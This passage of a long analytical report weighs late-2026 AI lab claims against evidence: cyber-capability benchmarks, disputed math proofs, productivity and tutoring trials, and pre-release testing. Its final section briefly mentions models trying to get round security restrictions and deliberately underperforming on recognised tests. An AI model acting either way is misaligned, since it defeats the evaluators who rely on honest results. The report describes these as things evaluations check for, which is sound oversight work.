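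### Better models, much the same economy

Usefulness is harder to measure than performance on a benchmark, and the record of forecasting it is mixed. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", while impressing people at the faster rate that others predict. The revenue figures count against this view, because customers don't usually pay that much for something they find useless.

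Still, the two companies' enormous revenue is small relative to the economy. If all $100 billion had come from American customers, it would have been about a third of one percent of the country's annual output. At the end of 2025, people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help. If AI cut the time for each of those tasks by a third, and the tasks were of average length, it would save just under 2% of all working time. A jump from 40% to 94% on FrontierMath wouldn't change that figure, because very few people do research mathematics for a living.

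Models can beat the forecasts while daily life changes less than company leaders promised. Todd accepts that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, and most forecasters had not expected them by now. He had written that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". The same forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve but were roughly right about how little the economy would change, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow.

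Forecasters have since moved a little towards the optimists. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and its experts raised theirs by 0.2. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Its high standard requires AI to outperform all but the top tenth of professionals on nearly all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it around 2050. Anthropic's deadline for powerful AI is a few months away, so at least one of Anthropic and the median expert is badly wrong about the work that benchmarks don't cover.

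## Do the labs' announcements hold up when outsiders check them?

Outsiders can often check within weeks what a lab says it has already done, while a forecast may take years to settle. "Hype" can refer to three faults in a lab's announcement. The result may be false. It may be true but oversold, for instance as new when it is old, or as a machine's own work when people steered it. Or it may be true while other people dispute who deserves the credit. A correct proof can be both oversold and the subject of a credit dispute, so neither problem is evidence that the proof is wrong.

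### Mythos Preview: exploiting flaws and finding them

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and writing exploits (inputs or programs that use a flaw to break in). Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first, which also kept most outsiders from testing it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an early reaction, based partly on this restriction, that the announcement "smells overhyped".

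The UK AI Security Institute did get access, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. But Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into one scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The sceptics who had rated the two models as equal had often relied on results for an earlier version of Mythos, or on tests where both models scored near the maximum. The intervals overlap, so Mythos's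 lead over the trend is better established than the size of its lead over GPT-5.5. One of the tests that raised Mythos's score the most, on exploiting blockchain programs, was Anthropic's own.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations that used Mythos, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it (3.6 times as high) in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and organisations that spent 3.6 times as much on searching might have got the same rise from an older model.

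Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned. One was real but minor, and the other four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had. But curl may have had few flaws left to find, and Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploit-writing was real, but that the gain in finding flaws was unclear and probably consisted mostly of fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Nothing in the announcement was false, but the advertised leap in finding flaws remained unproven. A fair test would give Mythos and an older model the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each one finds.

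### From old Erdős solutions to new ones

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI staff presented some of them as solved by a model, but the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Tech Jacks Solutions names Bloom as the main critic. The solutions were correct, and finding them was useful because a catalogue can list a problem as open when its keeper has missed a paper.

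The next failure was a false proof. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind six days later after outside criticism. The company still believed that at least five of the other proofs had a high chance of being right. It also disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry and, for some problems, chosen the best of several attempts.

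OpenAI's May disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture held up much better. Bloom, who had good reason to be suspicious, co-wrote the paper that verified it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Gowers as saying that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of a top journal, though he wrote this in a commentary that OpenAI had requested. In August a later model resolved Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183 (the Ramsey-number problem described earlier). Critics were therefore right to fault OpenAI's publicity in October, but that episode gave little indication of what its models would soon do.

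### Ten correct theorems and an incorrect press release

Those August solutions were among ten results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, the proof-checking program. The original announcement said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

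In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between the statement in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement that OpenAI advertises. Lean checks only that the proof of the Lean statement is valid. A person has to confirm that the manuscript's theorem matches that statement and judge the advertised achievement against earlier work.

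The audit covers 18 assessments of the ten mathematical results and finds no confirmed error in any main result. One reviewer wanted major revisions to the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture because some passages were too compressed to check by hand, but offered no counterexample. An apparent error in another proof came from the reviewing process, where software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol and so turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. Later research also supports some of the results. A mathematician named Zhou separately disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, with help from an OpenAI model, and another named Song proved a stronger version of the result on the closest vector problem.

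OpenAI's advertised claim about its math results did not hold up. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper citation. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the result on packing spheres in many dimensions relied on an argument from his 2016 paper, and accused OpenAI of plagiarism. The construction of a non-sofic group, one that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed its "no progress" wording and promised small updates to the paper, but maintained that it met the standards expected of human mathematicians.

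Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas behind the result on non-sofic groups, and blamed the company's "big PR machine" for exaggerating its originality. He still found the result worth building on, and later used it to construct another kind of non-sofic group.

OpenAI also put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Scientific American took this as the total for all ten, while the programmer Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. If the ten solutions cost $2,000 in total, but the model also failed on 90 problems at the same cost per problem, each solution would have cost $2,000 instead of $200.

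### Navier–Stokes and the fight over credit

On 8 September OpenAI announced a much bigger result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do not, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The proof uses a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows, so Scientific American considered the problem solved "as written".

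About twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had released closely related results, including a proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces both teams' work to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but the force needed to drive their combined flow was not smooth. The AI-assisted teams made the approach work with a smooth force. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for the earlier work. The main text of OpenAI's announcement does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

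In his statement, Buckmaster also raised the question of whether OpenAI had benefited from his private work. He and Alpöge had been using the company's coding agent, Codex, and OpenAI began its own effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected to them. Buckmaster said that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told him the model had no access to his prompts, but would not say whether its training had involved user data.

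OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first with their version of the Euler result. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer statement that it is "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system. That period includes the pair's breakthrough in August but not the earlier months of their project. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit and apologised for one remark.

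The proofs alone do not show whether the pair's prompts played a part in OpenAI's work. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved its Euler problem by a completely different method, which suggests independent work. Its Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, but both could have taken it from the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Only an inspection of OpenAI's training records could answer the question.

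OpenAI's account also shows how much people contributed. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes once the Euler proof looked promising, gave them that proof, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The rumour had suggested that a solution was within reach, which is useful to know when deciding where to spend millions of dollars. OpenAI disclosed all this, so the announcement did not oversell the model's independence.

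### What the mathematicians objected to

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, warned of convincing but incorrect proofs and of models that fail to cite the work they draw on. Its *Signatories* list has 4,487 names. One co-author, Michael Harris of Columbia University, told AFP that the labs were using mathematics "to attract investment", according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

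By September the main complaint had shifted from possible errors in the proofs to how companies pursue and announce them. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners issued a joint declaration, which Terence Tao published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that models can now solve major problems in many fields. They object that companies treat solutions as the goal, when mathematicians value them mainly as signs of new understanding, and that rushed announcements leave no time to explain the methods or cite earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, points out that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before.

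Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He argued that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, and that people already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb fully. That reasonably answers the worry about understanding, but it doesn't excuse missing citations, which are partly due to the models themselves. According to Nature, the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams found an "egregious" lack of citations in every model's answers in First Proof's second round.

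Gebru and Bender were right in September that some of OpenAI's results were less novel than it first said, but that did not make the theorems false. More proofs in Lean won't fix missing citations, because a proof checker cannot detect them. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematics at once, which the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power".

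People can also make mistakes when they translate a theorem into Lean. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that its team translated and reviewed by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. This risk is manageable for a famous problem, because experts can compare a short Lean statement with the original without reading the whole proof.

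### An enzyme system with no known function

On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and noticed a repeating pattern beside a known enzyme. The comparison to CRISPR suggested great promise, because CRISPR was also first noticed as odd repeats in bacterial DNA and is now the basis of a gene-editing technology. But Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reported the same day that nobody yet knew what the new system does. According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), biologists objected that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that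 the real discovery is working out its function.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said his team had already found the pattern. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists could not read them. Mestre stopped using Claude, but CNN reported in October that he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

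Two groups saw the pattern, which makes it more likely to be real but weakens the claim that it was new to science. Anthropic could not have found the Copenhagen work by searching journals, because the team had not published it. It might have learned of the work by asking a few specialists in these enzymes.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $70 billion. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve.) In October, Axios reported $50 billion. Its sources said the higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and the cloud company passes on $40 to OpenAI, the higher figure includes the full $100, while the lower one includes only the $40.

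Either method is legitimate if the company says which it is using. The $70 billion figure is better for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, while the $50 billion figure is closer to what OpenAI receives. Without that explanation, a reader in October could easily have thought that OpenAI had lost $20 billion in sales, or that somebody had invented that $20 billion.

### The most common fault, and how to catch it

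| Announcement | False result? | Oversold? | Credit disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | No | Yes, old solutions presented as new | No, earlier authors had clearly solved them |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Yes, one proof | No | No |
| Mythos Preview, April | No | Partly, the gain in finding flaws is unclear | No |
| Unit distance conjecture, May | No | No | No |
| Ten theorems, August | No | Yes, "no progress" was wrong | Yes |
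| Navier–Stokes, September | No | No | Yes |
| Enzyme system, September | No | Yes, as new and probably as a discovery | Yes |
| OpenAI's revenue, September | No, but the method was unclear | Yes, by the choice of method | No |

Overselling was the most common fault. It affected five of the eight cases at least in part, and only one case involved a false result. Most of these cases are well known because people argued about them, so the table doesn't show how often announcements go wrong in general.

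The labs mostly check whether a result is true. To catch overselling, they would need to show a few outside specialists the announcement as well as the proof or data before release. Critics found the problems with the August press release within days, so a week of such review could have prevented them. But specialists can't resolve a dispute about what a model learned from private conversations unless the lab lets an independent auditor inspect its training records.

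## Do AI products deliver in ordinary work?

Finding out whether an AI product helps an office or a school requires studying the people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think useful change will come slowly even if the models are excellent. Marcus makes the harsher claim that companies are getting little for their money.

### Why strong models need not bring fast change

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products that apply it, such as a code editor with AI. People have to adopt the products, and organisations have to change how they work before they get the full benefit.

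These stages run at different speeds. A lab may release a better model every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to connect it to patient records, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. In fields where errors are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind the technology. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan adds that we can't tell from testing a model whether products are useful.

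Understanding AI gives the electric motor as a precedent, following a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David. Manufacturers first sold electric motors in the 1880s, but factories didn't use them widely until the 1920s. A steam engine had driven all of a factory's machines through one giant shaft. Owners got the largest gains from electricity only after they redesigned their factories around a small motor at each workstation.

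The thesis is hard to refute early, because people who expect an AI takeoff also expect small effects before it. A jump in national productivity within a few years would count against the thesis, as would companies handing whole jobs in medicine or law to agents without reorganising first. A subtler sign would be if the delay between a better model and the extra finished work it brings got shorter with each model.

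The pair still hold the thesis and have since added detail to it. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan name unreliable agents as one cause of delay and explain how this view could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. In their view, high-stakes unattended work needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%.

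People who expect rapid change reply that a capable enough AI, unlike a motor, could learn a job. It could then join a company as a "drop-in remote worker", and nobody would have to redesign the office around it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, is an early reply to the essay. *ai is not normal technology* repeats some of Alexander's points with another year of evidence.

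Another argument for rapid change is that AI could speed up AI research inside a few labs, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. Outsiders can't easily test this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of this evidence.

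### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

Sceptics often cite a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

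The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who saw the study's design in advance, predicted even larger savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

With so few programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI because the programmers knew their code well and the projects had strict standards. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean AI is useless in other settings, or that later models won't help in this one. The gap between the programmers' beliefs about their speed and their measured times is the more lasting finding, since it casts doubt on every survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them.

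*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by contrast, found that developers with an AI tool that suggests the next piece of code completed 26% more tasks than those without it. It combines randomised trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Becker and colleagues distrust such counts because a developer can split one job into several, so they timed tasks that the programmers in their study had defined in advance.

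METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers these data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall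 and 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a large saving. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but the second trial is too weak to show how large the benefit now is.

Surveys give much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the effect of AI on their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team. The two can differ because people use AI to do work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive chart the project doesn't need. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could see the work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

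METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a newer method in which every participant works with AI. Each tried to speed up the same model-training script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task that a computer can score, and it doesn't show how people would have done without AI. But it suggests that gains measured with older models go out of date quickly.

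### More code, but not much more software

Saving time on a task matters to a business only if it leads to more finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

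| Stage of the work | Output, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before and human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (a simplification), the output of one stage is:

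output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code while people work no harder increases output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would increase output by only 26%, because people would still have to review the code and decide what to release.

New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and they can't see software that companies build for their own use.

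*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers some of that missing software, with records from 718 companies up to March 2026. After a company adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of completed tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. The gains in code are much smaller than in the GitHub study, partly because Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a company, including people who rarely used the agents.

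Both studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the idea that the tools don't work. But the effect on releases grew with each generation of tools, from 10% for autocomplete to 30% for all three, so the bottleneck isn't fixed. It could ease quickly if agents learned to produce code that needed little review.

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark Cognition launched in October 2026, tests for this by checking whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's changes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. At that rate, someone has to review every change. If a person must redo each rejected change, the model saves time only when reviewing a change takes less than 49% as long as writing it. Review will often be that quick for a long, routine change, but not for a subtle fix to a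 few lines.

Large software rewrites are the best case for AI. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised the work on about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support, and spent about $120,000 on AI. The engineer thought the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

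The Bun project works out to nearly 49,000 lines a day, more than anyone could read carefully. A rewrite can avoid the review bottleneck because the old program shows what the new one should do, and the old program's tests can catch many of the mistakes. New products have no existing program to copy. Both projects also belong to companies that sell AI coding tools, and failed rewrites get less publicity.

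### The claim that 95% of company projects fail

Marcus and others turned to MIT's NANDA project for evidence from business in general. Its report, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), claimed that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on $30–40 billion of investment in generative AI. In Fortune, Estrada's *MIT report* (2025) gave 95% as the share of company pilots that were failing. The NANDA researchers had reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, held 52 interviews and surveyed 153 senior leaders.

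BigDATAwire objects that the researchers hardly explain how they calculated the 95%, and that they counted a pilot as a failure if it didn't bring sustained profit gains, even if it helped in other ways. But in the researchers' own chart, about 20% of organisations had piloted a custom AI tool and 5% had put one into regular use, so roughly a quarter of those that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Kevin Werbach's demand that NANDA release its data or retract the report. AI Realist adds that the report's framing benefits NANDA, which promotes its own standard for AI agents.

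The figure also covers only custom tools. Understanding AI points out that the success rate for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT was 40%. Marcus cited the figure in The New York Times when he urged companies to drop one-size-fits-all tools in favour of narrow, specialised ones. NANDA's results undercut that use of the figure, because the general tools did much better.

A larger survey suggests that disappointment is common but far from universal. AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting* cites PwC's survey of 4,454 executives. Of these, 56% said they were getting nothing out of AI, while 12% reported both higher revenue and lower costs. These figures reflect executives' impressions, which may be no more accurate than the programmers' were.

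### An hour a week in Denmark

Denmark has better data because researchers there can link what workers say about AI to official records of their pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including teaching, accounting and software development. Users of AI chatbots saved an average of about 3% of their time, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard then compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and similar workers who hadn't. They found no effect in any occupation and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%.

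The time savings could have been real even though pay stayed flat. TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* reports that 3% to 7% of the gains reached workers' earnings. Even 7% of a 2.8% saving would raise pay by only 0.2%, too little for the study to detect.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, revised the limit to 2% and examined changes within workplaces in more detail. They found that 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some users took on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and this was about twice as common where the employer had actively introduced chatbots. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained people to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Employers who promote chatbots may attract workers who are keen to use them, but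 the pattern is consistent with much of the benefit coming from reorganising work.

These records end in December 2024, before most offices had agents that could carry out long tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports more recent tests of models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. In the October round, which included graphic design and planning research projects, the leading models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 65% on average.

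A few weeks later, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called the newer Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he meant as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He noted that this definition excludes most jobs, where computer use is only one task among many.

### Tutors and breast scans

Three randomised trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, which is more than a year of typical progress in Sierra Leone. Stronger pupils gained the most.

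*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found that the teaching site Khan Academy, with an AI tutor, produced only small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were similar without the tutor, which pupils seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same course at an American university, across 30 instructors, and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

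The trials differ in the pupils' age, the country and the tutor itself, so they can't show that the teachers made the difference in Sierra Leone. A Stanford review offers some support for that explanation. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) reports that students in the review generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. Only 52 of the review's 1,686 papers could test cause and effect.

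AI can do well in a narrow role such as breast screening. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared the usual reading of scans by two radiologists with reading by radiologists using specialised image software, which isn't a language model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

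The trial gives Marcus's preference for specialised tools better support than NANDA's figures do. But screening is unusually suitable for AI, since the task is the same each time and doctors eventually learn who had cancer. It is less certain whether earlier detection helped patients. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

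### Productivity and jobs by late 2026

Large effects on national output and employment hadn't appeared by the autumn of 2026, as Todd accepted, but modest gains would be hard to see in those figures. If AI raised output per hour by 2% over three years, it would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for other reasons.

Early investment can hide gains too. A company pays to train staff and rebuild its systems straight away, but the benefits come later. Economists call the resulting dip and recovery a productivity J-curve, and Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of the dip in Denmark. Computers followed a similar path in the United States. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came between 1997 and 2004. Disappointing figures in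 2026 therefore don't rule out later gains from AI, but companies that promised gains sooner can't defend themselves by promising them in ten years' time.

Employment data are no easier to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the number of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI had fallen sharply since 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, so chatbots are unlikely to have caused the Danish decline up to the end of 2024. Chen and Stratton found no significant loss of jobs at companies that adopted coding agents, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and is consistent with a loss of one engineering job in ten.

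Call centres are a more likely place to find losses. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, puts the number of jobs 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread, but the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, which has a large call-centre industry, contact centres and other outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association's figures in The Straits Times (November 2026), *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

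## Are models released before they have been tested enough?

Critics who say that labs release models too early are worried about worse outcomes than a company paying for an AI tool of little use, which it can cancel. They think longer testing would have prevented some of these outcomes. Safety critics make this criticism most strongly because they expect each new model to be more dangerous than the last, but Marcus and the critics of the industry's power make it too.

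### The steps before a release

The lab starts with pre-deployment evaluations, which test the model itself for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody to make a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as lying to users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. The model and its safeguards undergo a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Before employees can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI checks whether it tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of earlier programming jobs to see how it behaves.

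A lab in a hurry can skip the tests that take the most work. To find out what a determined criminal could get from a model, for example, testers give it extra training (fine-tuning) on a dangerous subject and then test it again. That takes special data, outside experts and time.

Outside testers may work alongside the lab's own staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early versions of a model, sometimes without its safeguards so that they can measure its underlying abilities. Some testers can also read the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that it is deliberately underperforming because it has recognised a test. Testers who have only a few days can run their standard tests but have little chance to follow up an odd result. OpenAI offers to pay testers, and payment never depends on the results. Testers sign non-disclosure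 agreements, and OpenAI has to approve what they publish. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester who thought the time was too short might need the company's permission to say so.

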